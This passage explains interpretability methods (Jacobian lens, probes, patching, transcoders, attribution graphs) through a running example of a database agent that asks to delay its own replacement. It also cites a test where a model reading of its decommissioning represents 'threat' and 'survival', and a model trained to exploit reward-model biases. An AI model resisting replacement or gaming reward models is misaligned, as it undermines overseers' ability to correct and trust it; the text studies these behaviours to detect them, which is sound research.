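Gurnee and colleagues, a team mostly at Anthropic, started from a different idea. They looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would affect the final layer at that position or a later one, $t'$. It averages the effect over positions and over a thousand samples of ordinary text:

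$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

$W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The output ranks the words that an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. Averaging over many texts filters out effects peculiar to one prompt.

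This gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the name *J-space* for activations that combine only a few of these directions, usually up to 25. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part of the activations never explained more than 10% of their variance beyond what random directions would explain. They compare J-space to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a small store of information that many brain processes can use, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

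*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the lens's top word in layers 22 to 24 is "spiders", which the prompt never mentions. At layer 25, the lens's top words shift towards ones such as "legs" and "claws".

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model uses such words by swapping them. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, they swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

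They also found the representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part changed it in 28%, even though that part was much larger. When they held the J-space fixed, swapping the outside part changed the answer in 6%.

Another experiment shows that a model can use the same information in two ways. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

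The result was similar for line lengths. The model could break lines in the right place without any numbers appearing in the J-space. When the model was asked how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear there, and changing them changed its answer.

This may be the closest thing to an internal sign of habit that current methods can detect. A well-practised response can use information without relying on the J-space, whether or not the information is also represented there. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way if training reinforced it enough. An agent that had asked for extensions thousands of times might therefore respond to the 17:00 notice without "delay" or "unfinished" ranking highly in the lens.

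### Removing the J-space

If the J-space carries intermediate steps, removing it should damage tasks that need them. Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten most active lens directions at each position across a band of layers. They spared words that the model was likely to write next, to avoid simply blocking its answers. Under the heaviest ablation, accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step fell to nearly zero, although the model still wrote fluently.

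They then tried a wider set of tasks:

- Scores barely changed on multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging grammar.
- Scores fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5 on questions with a hidden step, analogies, a simple cipher, summaries, translation, sonnets and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with no answer options.

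Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists "recalling simple facts" among the things that don't involve the J-space. The multiple-choice results support this, but scores fell sharply on TriviaQA, which also tests factual recall. Recognising the right answer in a list may need less of the J-space than producing it unaided. TriviaQA questions can also contain several clues that a model has to combine.

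The ablation itself might have contributed. In Nanda's example, the network looks up basketball at the token "Jordan". "Basketball" is not a likely next word there, so the ablation wouldn't preserve it and could delete a fact that the network had just retrieved. So it is safer to say that some kinds of factual recall survive.

On mathematics problems, the ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't have to hold the steps in the J-space when it writes them down. So if the database agent writes "the copy ends at 18:00, an hour after the replacement" before making its request, the request might survive the ablation even though it depended on reasoning.

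### Objections to the workspace result

Nanda accepts that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and he replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. But he considers a simpler explanation for some of them. Given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might identify France and then look up its capital. Alternatively, the direction for "Paris" might be roughly a general French direction plus a direction for capital cities. The model could then work out "French" and "capital city" in parallel and add them, without using France as an intermediate step. Swapping France for another country would change the answer in both cases.

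Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer. If both worked through the same general direction, they should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%. Nanda finds this persuasive for Claude. But on some of the prompts he tried with Qwen, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the simpler explanation remains possible for those prompts.

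The swaps are also unreliable for some kinds of content. The researchers used the same swap in prompts that asked for different facts about a country, a month, an animal or a number. It gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and none of the 48 with numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may find the wrong directions for them. So if a swap of "17:00" failed, we would learn little about whether the agent had used the time.

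In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers question the comparison with a workspace. In the traditional theory, the workspace connects specialised modules that work independently. A language model may have no such modules, only many circuits that vary in sophistication and in how closely they connect to one another. The researchers find the case for a global workspace inconclusive. If they are right about the circuits, there may be no sharp line between automatic and flexible processing, and an agent's request could fall anywhere between the two.

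Gurnee and colleagues themselves raise the most serious problem for telling recall from reasoning. They can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space, and they suggest that independence from it could define "automatic". A request that survives ablation of the J-space would then be automatic by definition, but researchers would still need other evidence to show that the request came from stored text or a habit.

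### Schemas that take several steps

Even a reliable test for multi-step processing would not distinguish a schema from a plan, because filling in a schema can also take several steps. To fill in the story of a machine that resists replacement, the database agent has to recognise that the notice is about itself, find a duty that its replacement would interrupt, and work out who could grant a reprieve. These steps depend on one another, and none of the conclusions are in the log. Similarly, a model that has seen many sonnets still has to find words that fit the form, and removing the J-space badly damaged its sonnets.

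Some calculation takes place outside the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swapping out the lens direction that stood for 4 or 17 had almost no effect, but swapping out the one for their sum, 21, changed the result. The model seems to have done the first addition elsewhere and then put the answer in the J-space. One answer can combine several kinds of processing, as in the Dallas example, where a shortcut ran alongside a two-step route.

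The words the lens finds can be equally ambiguous. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' tests, an assistant with access to a company's email read that an executive was about to decommission it. Before the assistant wrote anything, the lens's top words included "threat", "survival" and "shutdown". A model working out what the shutdown would prevent might well represent those concepts, but so might one continuing a story about a machine that fears being switched off.

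The lens also gives only a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues point out that finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" together doesn't show how the model relates them. If "replacement", "unfinished" and "delay" all ranked highly while the agent read its log, the model might have concluded that the replacement would leave the copy unfinished and that a delay would prevent this. Or it might just have activated three words that often appear together in emails about late projects. To tell which, researchers would have to find out how each representation affected the others.

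## How probes, interventions and attribution graphs trace a computation

While the database agent reads its log, its activations might represent "replacement", "unfinished" and "delay" at once. A probe can show that the activations contain this information, and an intervention can show that the request depends on it. An attribution graph can suggest which representation led to which.

### Reading activations with a probe

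To build a probe, researchers collect activations from many texts, label each one with the property they are looking for, and train a small classifier to predict the label. A common choice is a linear probe,

$$\hat{P}(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where $h$ is the activation at one layer and token position and $y$ is the label. The matrix $A$ has one row for each possible label. The probe multiplies each row by $h$, adds an offset from $b$, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only $A$ and $b$, so the language model stays as it was.

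For the database agent, researchers might write a thousand logs, with the copy due to finish before the replacement in only half of them. If a probe on the last token's activations could classify new logs correctly, those activations would contain something that separates the two groups. But the model may not have compared the two times, because a complex enough probe could extract both from the activations and compare them itself.

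Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this problem. They trained probes on ELMo, an earlier language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then made a *control task* by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeping that label wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to memorise them. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

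$$\text{selectivity} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{task}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}.$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The second probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could also memorise most of the random labels, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Barez and colleagues explain that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether a probe found the property or exploited something incidental.

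*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations can't encode the random labels. Its prompt-based probe scored 74% on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real task. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests suggested otherwise. A random label depends only on the word it is assigned to, and activations often make the word easy to identify, so a high score on random labels may be partly due to information in the activations.

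Controls can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls. A probe on the agent would need a similar control if, for example, the logs with unfinished jobs were the longest.

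None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information. The agent might represent the copy as unfinished for use in a progress report, while its request for the delay comes from a learned habit. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the information could be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

### Changing activations to test for use

Interventions test whether the output depends on an activation. If $h$ is the activation at the chosen layer and position, the three common changes are:

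- *patching*, $h \leftarrow h'$, where $h'$ comes from the same place in a run on another prompt;
- *steering*, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, which adds a direction $v$ with strength $\alpha$;
- *ablation*, $h \leftarrow h - (\hat{v}^{\top} h)\,\hat{v}$, which removes the part of the activation that lies along a direction $\hat{v}$ of length one.

To patch the database agent, researchers would first run it on the original log and record how likely it is to write the request. They would then run it on a log in which the copy finishes at 16:30 and store the activations. Finally, they would rerun the original log with one stored activation swapped in and let the later layers compute as usual. If the request became much less likely, information about the finishing time at that point in the network would affect the request. Repeating this for each layer and position would show where the information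 matters. The two logs should differ as little as possible, because a patch carries over every difference between the runs at that point.

A positive steering result is easier to obtain but is weaker evidence. It shows that a direction *can* produce a behaviour, but the model may not have used that direction on the original prompt. Steering strongly enough towards "delay" would probably make the agent ask for a delay whatever its log contained.

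Ablation comes closer to showing what the model's output depended on, but it can also do general damage. To check for this, Hanna and Ameisen intervened on randomly chosen features in a task where the model must write "a" or "an" before a noun. Zeroing these features occasionally hurt performance, and multiplying them never improved it. Boosting the features for the planned noun, however, helped models write "an" where they had previously failed, which is harder to explain as general damage.

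An intervention may produce a null result because the researchers chose the wrong place or direction, because another part of the network carries the same information, or because later components compensate for the change. So if the agent still made its request after researchers ablated "unfinished", the request might be a habit, or the model might have a second representation of the unfinished copy. The null result would be more informative if the same ablation made the agent answer wrongly when asked whether the copy would finish.

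### Replacing neurons with features

Patching and ablation test one place or direction at a time, and researchers have to decide in advance where to look. Attribution graphs help them find candidates. But people have to be able to interpret the parts of a graph, and MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things, partly because networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons.

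A *transcoder* is a separate network that researchers train to imitate an MLP using more readable parts. Given the MLP's input $h$, it computes

$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and most entries are zero on any input. The second equation is the decoder, which adds up the output directions of the active features, each scaled by that feature's activation, to approximate the MLP's real output $y$. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more or less likely.

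Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a *cross-layer transcoder*. Its features read from the residual stream $x^\ell$ at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a^k.$$

JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises

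$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell,i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec},i}\rVert\, a^\ell_i\big).$$

The first term penalises errors in imitating the MLPs. The second penalises active features, but the penalty levels off as a feature becomes stronger, which favours a few strong features over many weak ones. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 of the 30 million features were active per token.

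Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths in attribution graphs. When each layer has its own transcoder, a concept that persists through the network repeatedly appears as a new feature. On a prompt asking which country goes with Copenhagen, one path went through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version replaced with features in the first layer. Average path length fell from 3.7 to 2.3, though the shorter paths may leave out steps that the original network takes.

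### Building an attribution graph

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoder features gives a *replacement model*, which doesn't reproduce the original very well. For a small 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token in only half of their test prompts. Errors can also build up from layer to layer.

For any one prompt, they therefore build a *local replacement model* with two corrections. At each layer and position, they add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's output as a constant. These constants are the graph's *error nodes*. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match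 isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

Freezing attention makes the direct effects between features linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is how much each unit of it adds to the target's input, either through the residual stream or through the frozen attention. The weights on all the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. Within the local replacement model, these direct effects are exact. But while a graph can show that information about "17:00" reached a later position, it doesn't explain why the model attended to it there.

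### A toy graph

In a small attribution graph with invented numbers, the "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2. Each unit of that activation adds 1.5 to the "Texas" feature and 0.3 directly to the score for the output "Austin". "Texas" has no other inputs, so its activation is 3, and each unit of it adds 0.8 to the score. A "capital" feature adds another 1.0.

| Path | Calculation | Contribution to "Austin" |
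|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Austin | 2 × 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Dallas → Texas → Austin | 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 | 2.4 |
| capital → Austin | | 1.0 |
| Total | | 4.0 |

Ablating "Texas" would lower the score from 4.0 to 1.6, because the direct path from "Dallas" would remain. Ablating "Dallas" would remove both of its paths and lower the score to 1.0.

An attribution graph's edges describe the run that produced it and may not predict the effect of a large change, which can push a feature below its activation threshold. Suppose "Texas" is active only when its input exceeds 1, and someone reduces "Dallas" from 2 to 0.5. The input to "Texas" falls to 0.75, so the feature switches off and the two-step contribution disappears.

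A real graph has far too many paths to list, with up to millions of edges even for a short prompt. To choose which parts to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $N$ is the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence of each node on each other node along paths of any length is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I-N)^{-1} - I.$$

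In the toy graph, the rescaled edges into "Austin" are 0.15 from "Dallas", 0.6 from "Texas" and 0.25 from "capital". "Texas" gets all its input from "Dallas", so the total influence of "Dallas" on the output is 0.15 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.75.

*Pruning* then removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while the pruned graph accounts for about 20% less of the behaviour. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) automates attribution and pruning for several open models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

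Even a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes. Researchers usually group features with similar roles into *supernodes* by hand, so three features that respond to "Texas" in different contexts might become one box in the final diagram. This step relies on judgement. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature represented a sum ending in 5 when it was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

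Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group features based on short descriptions of them. In automated tests, its groups scored at least as high on interpretability as those made by people. But the method doesn't use the edges between features, so it can group two features that have similar descriptions but do different things in the graph.

### Testing the graph on the original model

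An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it gives researchers a hypothesis about the original model. To test the hypothesis, they change features in that model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

Some of these checks are bound to succeed. Ameisen and colleagues use *constrained patching*, in which they change a feature, compute the effect on the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, and hold those outputs fixed while the rest of the original model runs. They also freeze attention. Suppose a graph has a chain from feature A to B to C and then to a word. Turning A down will lower B almost automatically, because the intervention uses the same direct weights as the graph. It is more informative to check whether C and the word's probability also fall. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence,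 partly because the method doesn't guarantee those changes in the same way.

Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in an attribution graph and the measured effect on the second feature of ablating the first. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but a particular edge could be misleading.

Interventions can also help separate direct effects from indirect ones. Hanna and Ameisen boosted the "accountant" features while holding all other features fixed, and this affected the choice between "a" and "an" much less than boosting them without this constraint. The "accountant" features therefore seem to influence the choice largely through other features, such as those that promote "an".

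### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues' graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" shows how these steps fit together. They grouped its features into supernodes before measuring the effects of any intervention, so the results couldn't influence the grouping. The main paths are:

- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features;
- "capital" features activate features that promote saying the name of a capital;
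- both of these activate features that promote "Austin", which raise its probability.

"Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin". This is the shortcut, which could come from the many texts that mention the two cities together. "Texas" and "say a capital" connect directly to the output too, so the answer doesn't depend on a single chain.

The researchers tested the graph by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting each feature to a negative multiple of its original activation. Ameisen and colleagues explain that setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the output, perhaps because the features capture only part of a mechanism.

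Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals. The model therefore seems to work out the state and the kind of answer separately and then combine them.

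The researchers then made a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found features for California where the first graph had features for Texas. On the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

A model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin should not respond this way. The swap didn't change the "Dallas" features, so that link was presumably still raising the probability of "Austin", but the California features outweighed it. Because the researchers chose how strongly to activate those features, the result doesn't show how much each path contributed to the original answer. Swaps with places that aren't US states sometimes required stronger activation.

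The swap doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that Neel Nanda considered for France and Paris, in which the model adds a general direction for the place to one for capitals. The intervention on "Dallas" gives good evidence for the step from Dallas to Texas, but it is less clear how the model gets from Texas to Austin.

The intermediate step also seems to occur with places other than Dallas and in a model other than Claude. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 similar questions about US states and countries for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Their method found a group for the intermediate place in 97 of the graphs. Suppressing that group lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling its activation raised it, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly.

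*ADAG* (2026), another method for automatically grouping parts of a network, shows why it matters which answer replaces the old one, as well as whether the old one disappears. On a Dallas prompt, steering most of the groups left the probability of "Austin" above 99%. Steering one labelled "Austin Dallas capital" reduced it to 2.6%, but the most likely output became "0", at 66%. The group clearly mattered, but a change to "0" is much harder to interpret than a switch from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

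### What a graph of the database agent would need to contain

An attribution graph covers a single output token, so researchers would have to choose one, such as "delay" in the agent's message. If the agent had written some reasoning first, the graph might lead back only to the word "incomplete" in that reasoning, and they would need a second graph to explain that word. Length is also an obstacle, because at 235 active features per token, a log of 1,000 tokens would produce about 235,000 feature nodes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, many of which were much shorter than such a log.

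If the model is recalling the message, the strongest paths should run from the log's exact wording to features that promote the next words of the remembered passage. The two clock times might help the model recognise the passage, but a feature that compares them should have little influence on "delay".

If the model followed a schema, the graph would have features for the type of scene, such as a machine facing shutdown or a project running late, and these would activate features for pleading or asking for an extension. Separate paths could carry the operator's name and the times to the places in the message that mention them. If the schema also included comparing the times, its graph would be harder to distinguish from that of a plan.

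Lindsey and colleagues traced an attribution graph for a habit reinforced in training. Other researchers had trained the model to get high scores from *reward models*, which rate a model's answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. One supposed bias was toward recipes that include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features representing the biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Stronger paths ran directly to "chocolate" from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs. Training seems to have linked the response to recipes in general.

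The database agent's graph might similarly have a strong path from "something will interrupt the job" to "ask for more time" that bypasses any feature for an unfinished copy. A weaker path through such a feature could still contribute to the request. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the bias features, the model's answer changed from "chocolate" to "vegetables", so a habit and a represented aim can both affect the same response.

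Outcome planning would require the most elaborate graph, with features for the goal, the possible actions and their predicted results. An edge from "unfinished" to "delay" would not be enough, since a schema could produce that too. The effect of the predicted outcome on the choice would have to depend on the goal. Because the edges into a feature add up, the graph could represent this dependence with a feature that crosses its threshold only when the goal and the prediction are both active. Removing either should then weaken the request. The model could also combine the goal and the prediction by changing what it attends to, which a graph with frozen attention wouldn't explain.

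The graphs could also omit the rejected action, because by default they include only active features. If the model represented the option of saving its progress for the newer agent and then suppressed it, the feature for that option might be inactive by the time the agent writes "delay". To find it, researchers could compare the original log with one in which the operator has ruled out any delay, and look for features that are active only in the second run.

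## When a traced graph misdescribes the model

Suppose researchers trace the word "delay" in the database agent's message, and the attribution graph connects "the job is running late" straight to "ask for more time". No feature in the graph compares 17:00 with 18:00. The agent may have followed a habit, or it may have compared the times in a step that the graph left out. Several known faults of attribution graphs hide such steps and make a computation look more like recall than it was. Other faults, especially in the labels and the interventions, can make recall look like planning.

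### Several steps drawn as one

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce a network's outputs perfectly and still get its steps wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this on a toy network whose weights the researchers set by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. Its four inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 or −1, and it has to decide whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

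$$m_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad m_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad m_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad m_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $m_1$ or $m_2$ is 1, and if they match, both are 0. The other two neurons do the same for $c$ and $d$. A single neuron in the second layer then combines the results:

$$r = \mathrm{ReLU}(m_1+m_2+m_3+m_4-1).$$

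This equals 1 only if both pairs differ, so the second step depends on the results of the first.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features ever activated. Instead, four first-layer features each activated for one of the four inputs whose answer is "yes", and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. A reader of this transcoder's graph would conclude that the network had memorised a table of answers. A per-layer transcoder, whose features can write only to their own layer, preserved the network's second step.

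The sparsity penalty encourages this mistake. It depends on the length of all of a feature's output directions joined into one long vector. If a feature writes to $N$ layers, with an output direction of length $w$ in each, that combined length is

$$\sqrt{w^2 + \cdots + w^2} = w\sqrt{N}.$$

Separate features for each layer would have a total length of $Nw$. For 16 layers, that is $16w$ instead of $4w$. The penalty also levels off for strongly active features, so extra outputs add even less to it. Training therefore favours an early feature that writes the final answer over a later feature that represents an intermediate step.

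A lookup table is easy to build for 16 inputs, but ordinary text is so varied that a transcoder may have to keep more of the real steps. The evidence from language models is preliminary. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers throughout. In graphs for Gemma 2 made with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contributions to the most likely next word came from the first two layers, but every layer contributed in graphs made with per-layer transcoders.

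The two tools also produced different explanations of how Gemma 2 recites the MIT License, a standard software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model writes "sell". The per-layer graph had features for words about selling and for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features also activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and steering against them changed "sell" to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart to these verb features in the cross-layer graph, where the model seemed to recall the word directly from memory. They don't know Gemma's true mechanism, but the steering result suggests that general grammar contributes even to this memorised passage.

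Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a milder case. In a per-layer graph for the prompt about Copenhagen, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other in a chain that the team's cross-layer graphs can't show. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) adds indirect evidence from two open cross-layer transcoders, where the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less closely it matched any neuron in the original network.

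Matching the original model's outputs doesn't rule out this kind of error. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) compares circuits in models of different sizes and acknowledges that differences between the circuits could come from the transcoders. Its replacement for the smallest model agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens, and the paper concludes from this that transcoder quality doesn't explain why one type of circuit was missing. But the toy transcoder made no output errors and still missed a step.

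Interventions on the original network can show that a graph misdescribes it. Removing the second-layer neuron from the toy network destroys its answer, although the cross-layer graph has no active feature in that layer. If a cross-layer graph of the database agent showed no comparison of the two times, researchers could check a per-layer graph and then disrupt the layers in between. Until then, the missing comparison would be weak evidence of recall.

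### Relevant features and missing ones

Researchers can also test a transcoder on a real model whose mechanism they already partly understand. GPT-2 Small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, which requires a comparison much like the one the database agent has to make. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire looked for the same behaviour in a cross-layer transcoder.

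Some of the relevant features they found didn't depend on the starting year in the same way. The most influential feature for the answer "18" promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and mostly promoted years between 10 and 30. Many narrow features like this might together carry out the comparison, but someone who saw only a few could mistake it for a general preference for large numbers or a set of memorised cases.

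Error nodes hold whatever the features fail to reproduce. They have outputs but no inputs, so researchers can't trace a path back through them. The *replacement score* is the share of influence between the input tokens and the output that runs through features instead of error nodes. *Completeness* measures how much of the input to the graph's important nodes comes from something other than errors, so it gives partial credit for nodes that are only partly explained. For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues reported a replacement score of 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer ones. The completeness scores were much closer, at 0.80 and 0.78. The per-layer transcoders, which may preserve more steps, therefore also left more of this computation unexplained.

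*CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. Those figures come from different models, so they don't show that the method has improved by that much.

Even a moderate error can make a shortcut look more important. In the toy Dallas graph, the path through "Texas" supplied 60% of the influence on "Austin" and the direct path supplied 15%. Suppose the transcoder captured only 60% of the input to "Texas" and an error node supplied the rest. The two-step path would account for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the influence and the error node for 24%, while the shortcut would stay at 15%. Less of the network's two-step reasoning would be traceable, even though its computation had not changed.

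Error nodes can also make up most of a graph. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features behind the refusal. They suggest that the transcoder has difficulty reproducing the model's activations on such unusual text. The same problem could arise when an agent faces a situation unlike anything in its training, which is where new reasoning would be most interesting.

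### What the model attended to

Freezing attention can hide the most important part of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku's graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction of "Sally" as the next word, but it doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier name because "Aunt" came before it.

In another example, Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three lettered options. The graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but it left out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further investigation found three features that activate on correct answers, and interventions confirmed that these features were important.

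The database agent's graph might have the same gap. If the notice ended with "reply here to request a delay", the graph could show "delay" coming directly from those words, as though the agent had repeated a suggestion. But the agent might have attended to those words because it had already worked out that the copy would be unfinished.

To explain attention, researchers can break down the score that determines how strongly one position attends to another. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score for position $i$ attending to position $j$ is

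$$s_{ij} = h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j \approx \sum_p \sum_q a_p a_q \, d_p^\top W_Q^\top W_K d_q,$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices belonging to one attention head. The approximation writes each activation as a sum of feature directions $d$, scaled by their strengths $a$. Each term then gives the contribution of one pair of features, such as "unfinished job" at the current position and "way to get more time" in the notice. With 235 active features at each position, there would be about 55,000 such pairs for every pair of positions and every head.

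*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention in terms of interactions between features and adds this information to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for a small number of readable components that produce high attention scores. These methods could reveal reasoning that an ordinary graph leaves out. A graph that shows direct copying is therefore weak evidence of recall unless researchers have also examined the attention.

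### Features and labels that vary

A transcoder may divide a general concept into many specific features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features of larger transcoders tended to be less general. Barez and colleagues describe a related problem they call *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words starting with S might not activate on "short" because a feature for that word activates instead.

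Feature absorption can make general reasoning look like a collection of special cases. If a feature for database migrations absorbed part of a general "unfinished job" feature, researchers might conclude that the agent had a habit specific to databases. They could test this by training a linear probe for unfinished jobs of all kinds and checking whether it responds where the general feature doesn't.

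Labels can also overstate what a feature does. A feature that responds to emails about late projects might be labelled "predicts that the job will fail", which makes an ordinary schema sound like a forecast. Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure how coherent their hand-made groups of features were, and left readers to judge them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) controls for this problem by comparing interventions on a labelled group with interventions on the same number of random features in each layer, chosen from outside all the labelled groups. If the random features affected the agent's request just as much, the label would add nothing to the explanation.

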